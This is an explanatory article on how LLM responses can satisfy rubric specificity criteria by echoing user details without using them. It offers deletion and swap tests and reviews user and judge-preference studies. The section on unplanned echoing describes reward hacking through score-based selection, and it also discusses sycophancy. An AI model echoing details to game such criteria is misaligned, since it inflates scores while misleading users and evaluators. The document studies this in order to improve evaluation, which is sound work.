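# Echoing User Details to Satisfy Specificity Criteria in Response Rubrics

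## What echoing is and why a specificity criterion can reward it

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions that have no single correct answer, such as how to word a difficult letter or whether to leave a job. To score these answers, researchers and developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging a response. Many rubrics include a specificity criterion, which rewards a response for fitting the user's particular situation.

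Echoing, or restatement, is an easy way to meet a specificity criterion. The response repeats or paraphrases the names, facts, numbers and phrases that the user supplied but draws nothing from them. The criterion is meant to detect engagement, where the reasoning, information or recommendation depends on those details. The two can look alike, and the echoing response can score higher.

### How a rubric produces a score

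Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use with LLMs. It defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement. An analytic rubric scores qualities such as accuracy and tone separately. An atomic criterion is a yes/no proposition, so the scorer decides whether a response has some property, not how much of it.

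The scorer may be a human rater, either the user or someone standing in for the user, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. LLM judges can also work without a rubric, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two practices by whether the criteria are written down.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has 48,562 yes/no criteria, and a grader model decides whether a response meets each one that applies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some rubrics also weight their criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) labels each one minor, major or critical, while *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source scoring framework, allows negative weights and makes a separate call to the judge for every criterion. The raw score is the sum of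 *w* × *m* over the whole rubric, where *w* is a criterion's weight and *m* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. The specificity criterion therefore adds either its full weight or nothing, and the score does not show how the response met it.

### Why rubrics ask for specificity

In 2020 a Google team built Meena, a chatbot for conversation on any subject, and needed a way of scoring it that it could not exploit by giving safe, generic replies. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was "specific to the given context". In their example, someone says they love tennis. "That's nice" fails the specificity question because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply that shares the enthusiasm and mentions Roger Federer passes.

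To show that sense alone was too weak a test, the team made GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers marked 70% of its replies as sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. On specificity, GenericBot scored 0% and DialoGPT 39%. Averaging the two percentages gave GenericBot 35% and DialoGPT 51%, a much more believable ranking. Google Research's *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020), the blog post that introduced Meena, explains that "I don't know" is an appealing reply for a chatbot because it covers many possible inputs.

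Later rubrics address the same problem in advice, where a generic answer can be true and still not help the person. *HealthBench*, a UK Government BEIS page that explains how the medical benchmark works, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants her to start insulin. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and a competent leaflet on insulin might address neither fear. For counselling, 100 mental health professionals rated answers to real patients' questions in *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). One of their scales measures "how well the response is tailored to the user's particular context". Among the GPT-4 answers they rated lowest overall, 41.3% showed little personalization or relevance.

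The criterion addresses a real problem, but the wording of Meena's test left a gap. "You love tennis! That's nice" would pass because the word "tennis" keeps it from fitting dozens of other conversations, yet it contributes no more than "That's nice" did. Adiwardana and colleagues wanted to catch vague replies, which are harder to catch when they include the user's own words.

### One question, four responses

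Priya, an invented user, is a night-shift nurse in Leeds with two children. She has £6,000 in savings and owes £4,200 on a credit card at 24% interest. She tells a chatbot all this and asks whether to pay off the card. She has given eight details: her name, job, shift, city, children, savings, debt and interest rate. The table lists four possible responses and how many of these details each one repeats.

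| Response | Text | Details repeated |
|---|---|---|
| A: generic | It usually makes sense to clear expensive debt before saving, as long as you keep an emergency fund. Compare the interest you pay with the interest you earn, and think about how secure your income is. | 0 |
| B: echoing | Priya, as a night-shift nurse in Leeds with two children, £6,000 in savings and £4,200 on a card at 24%, you have a lot to weigh up. It usually makes sense to clear expensive debt before saving, as long as you keep an emergency fund. Compare the interest you pay with the interest you earn, and think about how secure your income is. | 8 |
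| C: engaged, with mentions | Pay it off now, in full. At 24%, a balance of £4,200 costs you about £1,008 a year, or £84 a month. Taking the money from your £6,000 leaves £1,800 for emergencies, and the £84 you stop losing each month can go towards building that back up. | 3 |
| D: engaged, by tacit use | Pay it off now, in full. The interest comes to about £1,008 a year, or £84 a month. You will still have £1,800 for emergencies, and the £84 you stop losing each month can go towards building that back up. | 0 |

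The first sum is 24% of £4,200, which is £1,008 over a year, assuming a constant balance and ignoring compounding. The second is £6,000 minus £4,200, which is £1,800.

Response A isn't wrong, and it gives the same general advice as C, but it leaves open the condition "as long as you keep an emergency fund", which is more or less what Priya was asking about. Response C settles that condition with a figure. Response B repeats the condition without settling it, after a sentence that only restates what Priya said. Under the deletion test, removing everything in B that only repeats Priya leaves A. Under the swap test, lowering her rate from 24% to 4% changes one number in B, while the interest calculated in C falls to £168 a year.

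C uses only three of the eight details, which is fine. Her name is irrelevant to the answer and her city barely matters. Someone could reasonably object that £1,800 is a small reserve for a household with two children, and a response that raised this would have used a fourth detail.

One way to score the four responses is to count explicit mentions, which are the user details a response names, whether or not it uses them. B, the echoing response, gets 8, C gets 3, and A and D get 0. D gives Priya the same recommendation and results as C, yet it ties with A, which would suit anyone with a credit card. A yes/no version ("the response mentions the user's circumstances") is hardly better, since it passes B and C and fails A and D.

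D's trouble is that her details shape the response without appearing in it. Some researchers have allowed for this kind of use. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, told their annotators to count a fact about the user as relevant if it would affect the response in any way, even if the response didn't name it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) separates knowing a preference from using it. One LLM judge checks whether an assistant can state a user's preference when asked. Another checks whether the assistant's response to a request takes the preference into account, using a response from a system that knows nothing about the user as a comparison. There is a good case that D would pass the second check, and almost none that B would.

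### Why the mention gets the point

A rater who has read Priya's message can easily see that B mentions Leeds. Checking whether Leeds matters takes more work, because the rater has to imagine the same question from a nurse in Hull, work out what the answer would have been, and compare the two, and nothing in B prompts the rater to do this. With D, the rater has to do extra work to give credit. They must notice that £1,800 is what remains of £6,000 after a payment of £4,200, although D mentions neither the £6,000 nor the £4,200.

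Raters have little time to imagine what the answer to somebody else would have been. The professionals in CounselBench took a median of 82 minutes over 20 answers, or about four minutes each. In that time they read the answer, rated it on six scales, copied out passages and wrote down their reasons, which is careful work by the standards of annotation.

High agreement between raters does not prevent a specificity criterion from rewarding echoing. Meena's crowd workers agreed less often about specificity (66% of the time) than about sense (76%), which suggests that they found specificity harder to judge. Their Krippendorff's alpha on specificity was 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The CounselBench professionals were far more consistent, with an alpha of 0.82, though the two figures compare only loosely because the scales and the averaging differ.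 Even a high alpha does not show what the raters agree about, since five people who all counted mentions of the user's details would agree perfectly.

The usual advice on writing rubrics also encourages criteria that echoing can satisfy. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends criteria that are true-or-false, objective, limited to one aspect and checkable without a search. One of its good examples is "Response mentions that George Washington served two terms." This is sensible for facts about the world, because the response has to supply the fact, so the mention is evidence that it contains the information. But a user detail is already in the question. "Response mentions that the user works nights" follows all of the guidance, yet a response can meet it by copying the user's message.

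*SCORE* (2026) has a similar design, which is defensible in its own setting. Its evaluators mark whether each claim in an answer about natural hazards states the type of hazard, the location, the timeline and the intensity in a form they can verify against retrieved documents. If the same method were applied to answers about a user's own circumstances, a response could meet the location criterion by repeating the location the user gave.

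In memory benchmarks, the user detail comes from an earlier conversation. *LongMemEval* (2024) tells its judge to accept a response to a question about preferences if it "recalls and utilizes the user's personal information correctly", and *Memory Tax* (2026) uses almost the same instruction. The word "utilizes" rightly requires more than recall. But when a response names a detail, the judge can see the recall directly and has to infer the use, so a judge that grades hastily or too literally may accept the mention as proof that the response used the detail.

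How closely real judges resemble mention counters is an empirical question. One small experiment suggests that seeming to know the user can raise a score by itself. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, prompted Qwen-3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. An LLM judge of personalization scored the result 1.78, against 0.81 for a generic response. Both scores are very low, and 0.81 falls outside the 1–10 scale that the paper gives for them, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret. Still, the judge gave the higher score to a response that could have fitted the user only by luck. Spohn and colleagues think the judge mistook general quality for personalization. This is not quite echoing, since the model had no details to repeat.

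There is also a decent argument for echoing. Li and colleagues want specific answers partly because personalized replies help people feel heard, and restating someone's situation may do that. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives the top mark on one of its scales to a response that "Clearly understands and reflects user's situation", and "reflects" could cover a plain restatement. Echoing may belong in a rubric for emotional support, but the rubric needs to credit it separately, as acknowledgement, because Response B could make Priya feel thoroughly heard without telling her anything new about her card.

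### What echoing is not

Echoing often occurs alongside agreement with the user, but the two are different. A response can agree without repeating any details, and B repeats all of Priya's details even though she had taken no side for it to agree with. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define AI sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation of a fact, judgement or feeling the user asserts. They treat personalization as a separate dimension, the extent to which a flattering message fits the particular person. In their account, much personalization is shallow, as when a stock phrase such as "That's a great point" comes with an add-on about the marketing background the user disclosed earlier in the exchange. The praise is the sycophancy and the add-on is the echo, and a response could contain either one alone.

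Du and colleagues expect flattery combined with a personal detail to do more harm than flattery alone. They imagine a user who wants to put all of their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. "That's a great idea" might not persuade the user of much, but the same praise with a reference to their expertise in finance gives them a reason to trust the plan, drawn from their own background. The proposition is theoretical and doesn't yet have experimental support, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that the added detail is harmless.

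Repeating the rubric's own words is different again, because the response then copies from the scorer's document, which the user has never seen. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) treats this as a nuisance to exclude. Its prompt for writing answers that will pass a rubric forbids "rubric echo". It then uses a separate comparison to determine which of two answers serves the user's true need. A response that announces "this advice is tailored to your circumstances" claims to have met the criterion without repeating even one user detail.

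Echoing can develop without anyone planning it, although people often describe it as gaming the rubric. Du and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy, which is a deliberate strategy in people but emerges in AI systems from training data, optimization objectives and design choices. Selecting responses by score is enough to produce echoing. Suppose someone generates four responses to each of a thousand questions, some of which happen to open with a summary of the user's situation, and keeps whichever response mentions the most details. The responses kept will mostly look like B, though neither the model nor the person was trying to cheat. If those responses then become training material, the result is reward hacking, in which the measured score rises with no improvement in what it was meant to measure. The same selection happens without training when a team tries ten sets of instructions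 for its chatbot and ships the set with the best specificity score.

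## How to tell restatement from engagement

To penalise echoing, a rater has to recognise it within a single response, one detail at a time. Conversation researchers and counsellor trainers faced much the same problem long before chatbots. The researchers noticed that repeating someone's words is weak evidence of understanding them, and the trainers needed to measure how often a counsellor goes beyond what the client said.

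### Claiming and demonstrating understanding

Harvey Sacks, who founded conversation analysis (the close study of how people talk to each other), invented an exchange to show the difference between claiming to understand and demonstrating it. Someone asks a visitor where they are staying, and the visitor says "Pacific Palisades", a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Replying "oh Pacific Palisades" only claims understanding, since anyone who heard the words could repeat them. Replying "oh at the west side of town" demonstrates it, because the speaker needs to know where the place is. Mondada (2011), in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction*, calls the repetition "equivocal", since it doesn't show whether the speaker knows the area.

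A redescription can also be useful when it is wrong, because it exposes the misunderstanding. If the speaker had said "oh in the center of town", the visitor would have noticed the mistake and could have corrected it, whereas repeating the name would have hidden it. A rater therefore needs to judge engagement and accuracy separately. A response that draws a false conclusion from a user detail has still engaged with it, so the marks it loses should be for accuracy.

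Saying "I understand" is no better evidence of engagement than repeating the user's details. Mondada explains that "understand", like "win", reports a success without describing how the person achieved it. "I understand your situation as a night-shift nurse" just adds a user detail to such a report. People usually show their understanding while answering, agreeing or asking for something, without announcing it. Response D does this when it tells Priya that she will still have £1,800.

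### Four uses of a detail

To apply Sacks's distinction, a rater can first list the details the user gave. For each detail, the rater then finds every place where the response names it or contains something that depends on it, because a response can use a detail without naming it. Each of these places belongs to one of four classes.

| Class | What the response does | Example, using Priya's interest rate |
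|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | Gives the detail back in the user's words | "Your card charges 24% interest." |
| Paraphrase | Gives the same information in other words | "You pay nearly a quarter of the balance in interest each year." |
| Inference | States something the user did not say | "The card is costing you about £84 a month." |
| Application | Lets the detail change the advice | "At that rate, clear the card before you add to your savings." |

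Verbatim repetition and paraphrase are echoing, while inference and application are engagement. Raters will mostly disagree about whether something is a paraphrase or an inference. A workable rule is that an inference requires another detail or some knowledge of the world besides the detail itself. Calculating the £84 requires the balance as well as the rate, and writing "the west side of town" requires a rough map of Los Angeles, so both are inferences. "Nearly a quarter" requires only the 24%, so it is a paraphrase. Where one sentence fits two classes, the rater should record the more demanding one. "At 24%, a balance of £4,200 costs you about £1,008 a year" repeats two details to make an inference, so it counts as an inference.

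All eight details in Response B are verbatim repetitions. Almost any list of eight facts would support its remark that Priya has "a lot to weigh up", so the remark isn't a useful inference. In C, the cost of the interest (£1,008 a year, or £84 a month) and the £1,800 are inferences. "Pay it off now, in full" is an application, since it is possible only if her savings cover her debt. D contains the same inferences and application. A contains nothing to classify.

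An inference should earn credit under a specificity criterion only if it bears on what the user asked. Priya never said that working nights is exhausting, so a response that says so has added something, but the addition is a guess about night workers in general and has no bearing on the card.

### The deletion test

The deletion test and the swap test are working tests for a person with a response in front of them. They produce reasons that raters can argue about, not measurements. The deletion test has four steps:

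1. Write a generic answer to the question without the user's details. For Priya the question becomes "Should I use my savings to pay off my credit card?", and Response A will do as the answer.
2. Strike out every phrase in the response that only repeats or paraphrases a user detail. Where a detail feeds a calculation or a reason, strike out the detail and keep the result.
3. Repair the grammar without adding information.
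4. Compare what remains with the generic answer. If it offers nothing more, the response was echoing.

Response A has nothing to strike out and is already the generic answer. Striking out B's opening sentence turns it into A. Striking out the 24%, the £4,200 and the £6,000 from C leaves Response D, give or take a few words. D also has nothing to strike out, but it includes the £1,008, the £84 and the £1,800, which no generic answer could contain. The test therefore groups B with A and C with D, which a count of mentions did not.

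The weakness of the deletion test is that any extra material survives it, including invented figures and advice that has nothing to do with the user. Advice to open a building society account and move £50 into it on the first of every month goes further than Response A, but a chatbot could give it to anyone.

### The swap test

The swap test looks for dependence directly:

1. Pick a detail that ought to matter, and write down how a good answer would change if the detail were different. Doing this before rereading the response makes it harder to excuse whatever the response happens to contain.
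2. Change the detail by enough to matter. Raising Priya's savings to £7,000 would leave the advice alone, but lowering them to £3,000 would not, because they would no longer cover the debt.
3. Reread the response, unaltered, as though it answered the new message. Mark every statement that has become false or turned into bad advice.
4. Ignore the repeated detail itself. If there are no other marks, the response has not engaged with that detail.

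| Response | What remains after deletion | What fails when savings fall to £3,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Nothing | Generic |
| B | A | Only the "£6,000" | Echoing |
| C | Roughly D | The £6,000, the £1,800 and the advice to pay in full | Engaged |
| D | D | The £1,800 and the advice to pay in full | Engaged |

If Priya had £3,000, she could empty her account and still owe £1,200, so she couldn't follow the advice in C and D. If the interest rate were 4% instead, the card would cost her £14 a month, and the case for spending most of her savings on it would be much weaker.

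The test can also reveal details that a response neglected. C would read just as well if Priya had no children, which suggests that it treats £1,800 as enough without taking the children into account.

Rereading the same text is quick, but it can mistake generic advice for engagement. Suppose a chatbot tells every cardholder to pay in full, whatever they have saved. That advice would become bad for Priya if her savings fell to £3,000, so it would seem to depend on her savings even though it doesn't. To catch this, the rater has to send the altered message to the same chatbot and compare the two answers. The comparison can also show whether the chatbot changes its advice when Priya's name is changed to Peter, which would be a cause for concern rather than a sign of engagement. Because two answers can differ by chance, this test needs repeated runs, which software does better than people.

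### How counsellors draw the line

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit, such as heavy drinking. Much of the skill lies in reflections, statements that return to clients some of what they have just said. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) gives coders rules for scoring recorded sessions with the code, known as the MITI, usually using a random 20 minutes of each. The developers' page, CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, lists this version as the latest.

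The manual defines simple reflections as those that "add little or no meaning (or emphasis)" to the client's words, and complex reflections as those that add "substantial meaning or emphasis". In one example, a client complains about a woman's third speeding ticket in three months, worries about the insurance and says "I could just kill her". "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection, while "This is the last straw for you" is complex, presumably because the counsellor inferred from the series of annoyances that the client had reached a limit.

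Three of the manual's rules would transfer well to a specificity criterion:

- A coder who can't decide between simple and complex records a simple reflection.
- A summary of several statements is simple unless the counsellor uses it to add a point or a direction.
- A counsellor earns no credit for restating something only to introduce a question.

The rule about questions suggests a similar rule for answers. An opening such as "With £6,000 in savings and two children" should get no credit if it only announces the topic.

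When a counsellor's turn contains both simple and complex reflections, coders record only a complex one. The same rule works for a sentence that mixes repetition with inference, which would count as inference. If the rule were applied to a whole response, though, one good inference would be enough to count the response as engagement, even if four paragraphs only echoed the user.

The manual also suggests how often counsellors should go beyond the client's words. A counsellor's competence is fair if 40% of their reflections are complex, and good if 50% are. Moyers and colleagues say these thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack validity data. There is no reason to apply the numbers to answers about credit cards, but they show that half of a good counsellor's reflections can be simple.

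Coders find the boundary difficult. In *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)* (Moyers, Rowell and colleagues, 2016), four raters scored 50 recordings. Their reliability was good to excellent on everything except the percentage of complex reflections and a measure of how well counsellors emphasised the client's autonomy. *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* compares two raters on an earlier set of measures, using the intraclass correlation, which shows how well raters' totals agree and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The correlation was 0.83 for simple reflections and 0.63 for complex ones, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.85 for the complex ones. Complex reflections were scarce in those consultations, with one rater finding an average of 0.9 per session and the other 0.4, and this probably contributed to the lower agreement.

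Totals can also make agreement look better than it is. Klonek, Quera and Kauffeld (2015), in *Coding interactions in Motivational Interviewing with computer-software*, give the example of two coders who each use code A once and code B once, but on opposite sentences. Their totals match perfectly, yet they agree about neither sentence. Results for an earlier German version of the MITI, which Klonek (2014) presented in a set of slides, show how large the gap can be:

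| Code | Agreement on totals (intraclass correlation) | Agreement on each utterance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflections | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Complex reflections | 0.91 | 0.66 |

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0.48 is moderate at best. Some of the disagreement may be over whether an utterance is a reflection or a closed question, since the two can differ only in tone of voice. Still, someone applying a specificity criterion has to judge a particular response, so agreement on each utterance is the better guide to how much agreement to expect.

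Restatement can be hard to tell from engagement when a response names a feeling, because doing so sometimes adds something and sometimes doesn't. The MITI manual treats "You're furious" as a simple reflection after "I could just kill her", but treats "You are angry and frustrated" as complex when a client says they are tired of being told what to do and nobody understands how hard it is. The difference is probably how plainly the client had already expressed the feeling. *Beyond Reflection* (2026), which labels Japanese text counselling, classifies responses by subject instead. It counts restating facts as paraphrase and voicing an emotion or a personal meaning as reflection, which it matches to complex reflection. By that rule, "You're furious" would probably count as complex. The MITI's approach is better for a specificity criterion because it compares the response with what the person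 had already said.

Language models also produce both kinds. In *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections* (2024), annotators called a reflection simple unless it made a plausible assumption about the client's emotions, values or reasoning. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for complex reflections, the annotators classed 74% or 87% of the results as complex, depending on how the researchers combined the votes.

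*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPITOME, a similar scheme for scoring replies to people who post about their distress in online peer support. One of its three scales, interpretation, covers how well a reply communicates an understanding of what the person is going through. If someone writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack, "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation because it only mentions understanding, while "This must be terrifying" is a strong one because it specifies the feeling. This is very close to Sacks's distinction between claiming and demonstrating. Annotators scored 10,143 pairs of posts and replies and found 293 weak interpretations and 2,672 strong ones, so supporters who offered an interpretation usually said something specific.

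EPITOME would be the wrong scale for Priya's question, though. A reply that only gives advice scores zero for empathy, so C would score zero for interpretation despite its arithmetic. Its annotation method is more useful. Sharma and colleagues had annotators highlight the words that justified each rating. A rater who wanted to credit B for specificity would have to highlight "Leeds" and then find something in the response that followed from it.

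Training matters in both fields. Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers with phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 posts each, and reached an average kappa of 0.69. For *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist studied the MITI manual and 20 example transcripts, then coded three rounds of ten and discussed their disagreements before coding the main set. Raters who get only a one-line specificity criterion will probably do worse.

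### When restating is useful

People repeat each other's words for good reasons, and a rater who treated every repetition as padding would mark down some good answers. Raters can avoid this by deciding what a restatement must accomplish to count as substance.

**Confirming an ambiguous request.** Restating an ambiguous request counts as engagement if the response commits to one reading and the user could sensibly reply "no, I meant the other one". Priya's 24% could be the rate she pays now or the rate that will apply when an introductory offer ends. A response might say that it has assumed she pays 24% today, and that she could hold on to her savings for longer if an offer is still running. She can correct that assumption, whereas she would agree with "You have a card at 24%" in either case. Similarly, under the MITI, if a client says they can't keep using, the reply "You're certain you don't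 ever want to use heroin again. Is that right?" is credited as both a complex reflection and a question.

**Exposing a wrong premise.** Suppose Priya adds that her savings earn 5%, and that £6,000 must surely earn more than a debt of £4,200 costs. The response has to restate that belief to correct it, since the savings earn £300 a year and the card costs £1,008. The restatement counts as engagement if the response identifies the premise as wrong and explains why. Repeating it neutrally leaves the error uncorrected. Counselling is a poor model here, because the MITI counts correcting a client as confrontation, a mark against the counsellor. An example is telling a client who claimed to eat five pieces of fruit a day that their chart shows two. Avoiding such corrections may suit a therapy that draws out the client's own motives, but Priya asked about money and needs to know that her sums are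 wrong.

**Setting out the inputs of a calculation.** C repeats three figures because it calculates with them. Showing them lets Priya check the sums and notice if she mistyped her balance. Inputs count only if the response uses them and shows the result, and B lists the same three figures without calculating anything. The engagement in C is in the results, which is why D passes both tests without showing any inputs. If a rubric's author wants working that the user can check, that deserves its own criterion.

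**Showing a distressed person that they were heard.** According to the MITI manual, used in counselling, simple reflections may mark intense emotions. On its five-point empathy scale, a counsellor can reach 4 by accurately understanding what the client has said outright, while a 5 also requires understanding what the client means but has not said. If Priya had written that she comes home from her shift and lies awake doing sums, a response could acknowledge her distress by restating that, but not by reciting her city and savings. The restatement has to pick out what is weighing on the person and describe it accurately, and it earns credit for acknowledgement, not specificity. Whether people like being paraphrased has to be tested by experiment.

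### Two borderline cases

Tom, another invented user, sends a long message about changing jobs. He says near the top that he will resign on 1 April. Several paragraphs later he mentions that his contract requires three months' notice, and in the last line he says that his new employer expects him on 1 June. The chatbot replies, "You resign on 1 April, your notice period is three months, and the new job starts on 1 June."

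Every fact in that sentence is Tom's, so the deletion test removes all of it. But the sentence shows him that his notice runs until the end of June, a month after the new job begins, which he seems to have missed. Under the MITI's rule, a summary that adds a point or a direction counts as complex, and the chatbot added a point by selecting three facts from a long message and putting them side by side. A summary of the whole message would have contained the same facts without drawing attention to them.

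The sentence probably deserves credit as an inference, though an unsure rater could reasonably apply the default and refuse credit. The swap test supports giving it. If Tom's notice period were one month, there would be no reason to pick out those three facts, whereas a full summary would read just as well. Adding "so you would still owe your old employer a month" would have removed the doubt.

In the other case, a chatbot tells Priya, "Because you work nights, set up a direct debit so that you never miss a payment." This is echoing by both tests, although the word "because" makes it look like an application. Without the opening clause, the advice would suit any cardholder, and it would be just as sound if she worked days. Someone could argue that a person who sleeps through the day is more likely to forget a bill, which is plausible, but the response doesn't include that argument and the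 rater shouldn't supply it. The chatbot could have earned the credit by suggesting a payment reminder for the start of her shift instead of nine in the morning, when she is probably asleep.

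## What people reward when their details are repeated

If users liked having their details repeated, that would be a reason to reward echoing even when it adds nothing to the advice. Whether they like it seems to depend on the setting. Restaurant customers and many recipients of marketing emails have responded well to it, but people comparing two chatbot answers to their own questions have responded less well.

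### Answers to people's own questions

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant built a memory profile by running a prompt in their own ChatGPT account and then adding events from the past month. They also provided real questions they had asked in that account. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answer it twice, once with the memories and once without. Participants saw the two answers side by side, without being told which was which, and chose the one they would rather receive. After quality checks, the researchers kept 821 judgments from 87 people.

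Each answer with memories came from one of three prompts. A conservative prompt allowed the model to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. An ordinary prompt instructed it to work in relevant memories naturally. An aggressive prompt instructed it to look for connections everywhere and to "Explicitly reference relevant memories in your answer", which is close to an instruction to echo.

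| Prompt | Preferred the answer with memories | About the same | Preferred the answer without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43.3% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary | 38.7% | 19.4% | 41.9% |
| Aggressive | 34.6% | 16.2% | 49.3% |

The gaps of about three points under the conservative and ordinary prompts could easily be chance, since each prompt had only about 270 judgments if they were spread evenly. The gap of nearly 15 points under the aggressive prompt is harder to attribute to chance, although each person judged several pairs, so the judgments aren't fully independent.

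Preferences also varied by model. Under the ordinary prompt, participants preferred GPT-5.2's (44.1% to 34.9%) and Claude Opus 5's (48.1% to 36.5%) answers with memories, but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them (59.5% to 30.7%). All three models had the same kind of information and the same instructions, so the difference probably lies in how they used the information.

People's preferences were also rather unstable. Ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability *p* each time, two judgments agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. Under this simple model, people misreport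 their preference in about one judgment in five.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of echoing, because the models wrote each answer from scratch and the two answers to a question could differ in reasoning, length and layout as well as in the details they repeated. An LLM also screened up to 100 pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences traceable to memory. Most pairs like Priya's Responses A and B, which give the same advice with and without a list of her details, would have failed that screening.

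The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 291 pairs of answers with a clear preference. The two strongest predictors of choosing the answer with memories were that it had more headings and was longer than the other answer. The next strongest were how relevant the memories were to the question and whether the evidence justified the answer's assumptions about the user. People were less likely to choose an answer that assumed too much about the user. None of the model's twelve features counted explicit mentions of user details, so the results can't show whether people rewarded or punished the mentions themselves.

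Examples from the study show that preference follows engagement only loosely. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or spread them over a few evenings. The chatbot couldn't tell what "them" meant until it was given memories that mentioned the Tom Holland Spider-Man trilogy. It then recommended one film per night over three evenings, using the memory tacitly, without naming the trilogy. It also pointed out that the participant usually relaxes by watching TV, which added little to the advice. The participant thought the answer with memories was slightly better.

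The other participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. According to one memory, they were most productive at noon, and the answer that used this memory scheduled the main block of work from 12:00 to 2:00. That schedule applies the detail and passes the swap test, because someone who works best at night would need a different one. The answer without memories didn't specify an hour but gave a fuller plan, with a late run-through and a buffer the next morning. The participant rated the answer without memories much better. Neither participant gave a reason, but someone who took this second choice as a judgment of specificity would have marked down the more specific answer.

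### What the automatic evaluators chose

The researchers also tested whether automatic evaluators could predict the 291 clear preferences. The evaluators included GPT-5.2, acting as an LLM judge, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model. Developers train reward models to score responses, then use the scores to train other models. GPT-5.2 and Skywork both received the question, the retrieved memories and the two answers, although Skywork scored each answer separately.

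Users chose the answer with memories in 45.0% of these pairs. The GPT-5.2 judge chose it in 67.2% and Skywork in 81.1%. The judge agreed with the user in about 58% of pairs, and Skywork did in 52.9%. Always choosing the answer without memories would have matched the user's choice 55.0% of the time.

When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, the share of pairs in which it chose the answer with memories fell from 81.1% to 19.6%. The answers hadn't changed, so removing the list of memories must have caused the reversal. Skywork may have been rewarding overlap between the answer and the list, much as a mention counter would, or it may have been detecting real use of the memories, which it couldn't do without seeing them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but Skywork didn't agree well with users with or without the memories in its input.

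When the researchers gave the judge, GPT-5.2, a rubric and told it not to prefer an answer merely for being longer or making more personal references, its agreement with users rose only from 58.1% to 59.6%. The judge's stated confidence was little help in finding its mistakes, since it averaged 76.6 out of 100 when the judge was right and 73.8 when it was wrong.

The users' own inconsistency accounts for part of these low scores. Under the same simple model as before, the 73.9% agreement on clear preferences implies that a single judgment matches the person's settled preference about 85% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore match only about 85% of the recorded choices, but that is still far above a score of 58%.

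### Repetition that carries no information

Some older experiments outside AI isolate echoing much better because they come close to matched pairs, in which two responses have the same substance but only one echoes the person's details. In a restaurant, for instance, customers get the same meal whether or not the waitress repeats their order.

Van Baaren and colleagues (2003), in *Mimicry for money*, had a waitress repeat the orders of half her customers word for word. Those customers left significantly larger tips than the others. The others may have tipped less because they felt ignored, so a second experiment also measured the average tip beforehand. Repeating the order raised tips above that baseline too. The size of the effect is less certain. Time magazine reports a 70% increase, while ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* reports that tips almost doubled.

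When a waitress repeats an order, the customer also learns that she heard it correctly. Van Baaren addressed this in a later article for a hotel and restaurant journal. Waitresses in the Netherlands made sure customers knew their order had been taken, in one case by writing it down in front of them. Verbatim repetition still earned larger tips than either written acknowledgement or a spoken paraphrase. This suggests that popularity may not track engagement, because repeating an order verbatim takes less understanding than paraphrasing it.

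Marketing researchers have run similar tests on a far larger scale. Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta (2018), in *Personalization in Email Marketing*, worked with companies that sent experimental adverts to millions of people. In the main experiment, putting the recipient's name in the subject line had three effects:

- The share of recipients who opened the email rose from 9.05% to 10.80%.
- The share who became sales leads rose from 0.39% to 0.51%.
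- The share who unsubscribed fell from 1.2% to 1.0%.

The name contained no information about the product. Much of the increase in leads could have come from more people opening the email, since leads per opened email rose only from about 4.3% to 4.7%. Sahni and colleagues think the name made people put more effort into reading the rest of the message.

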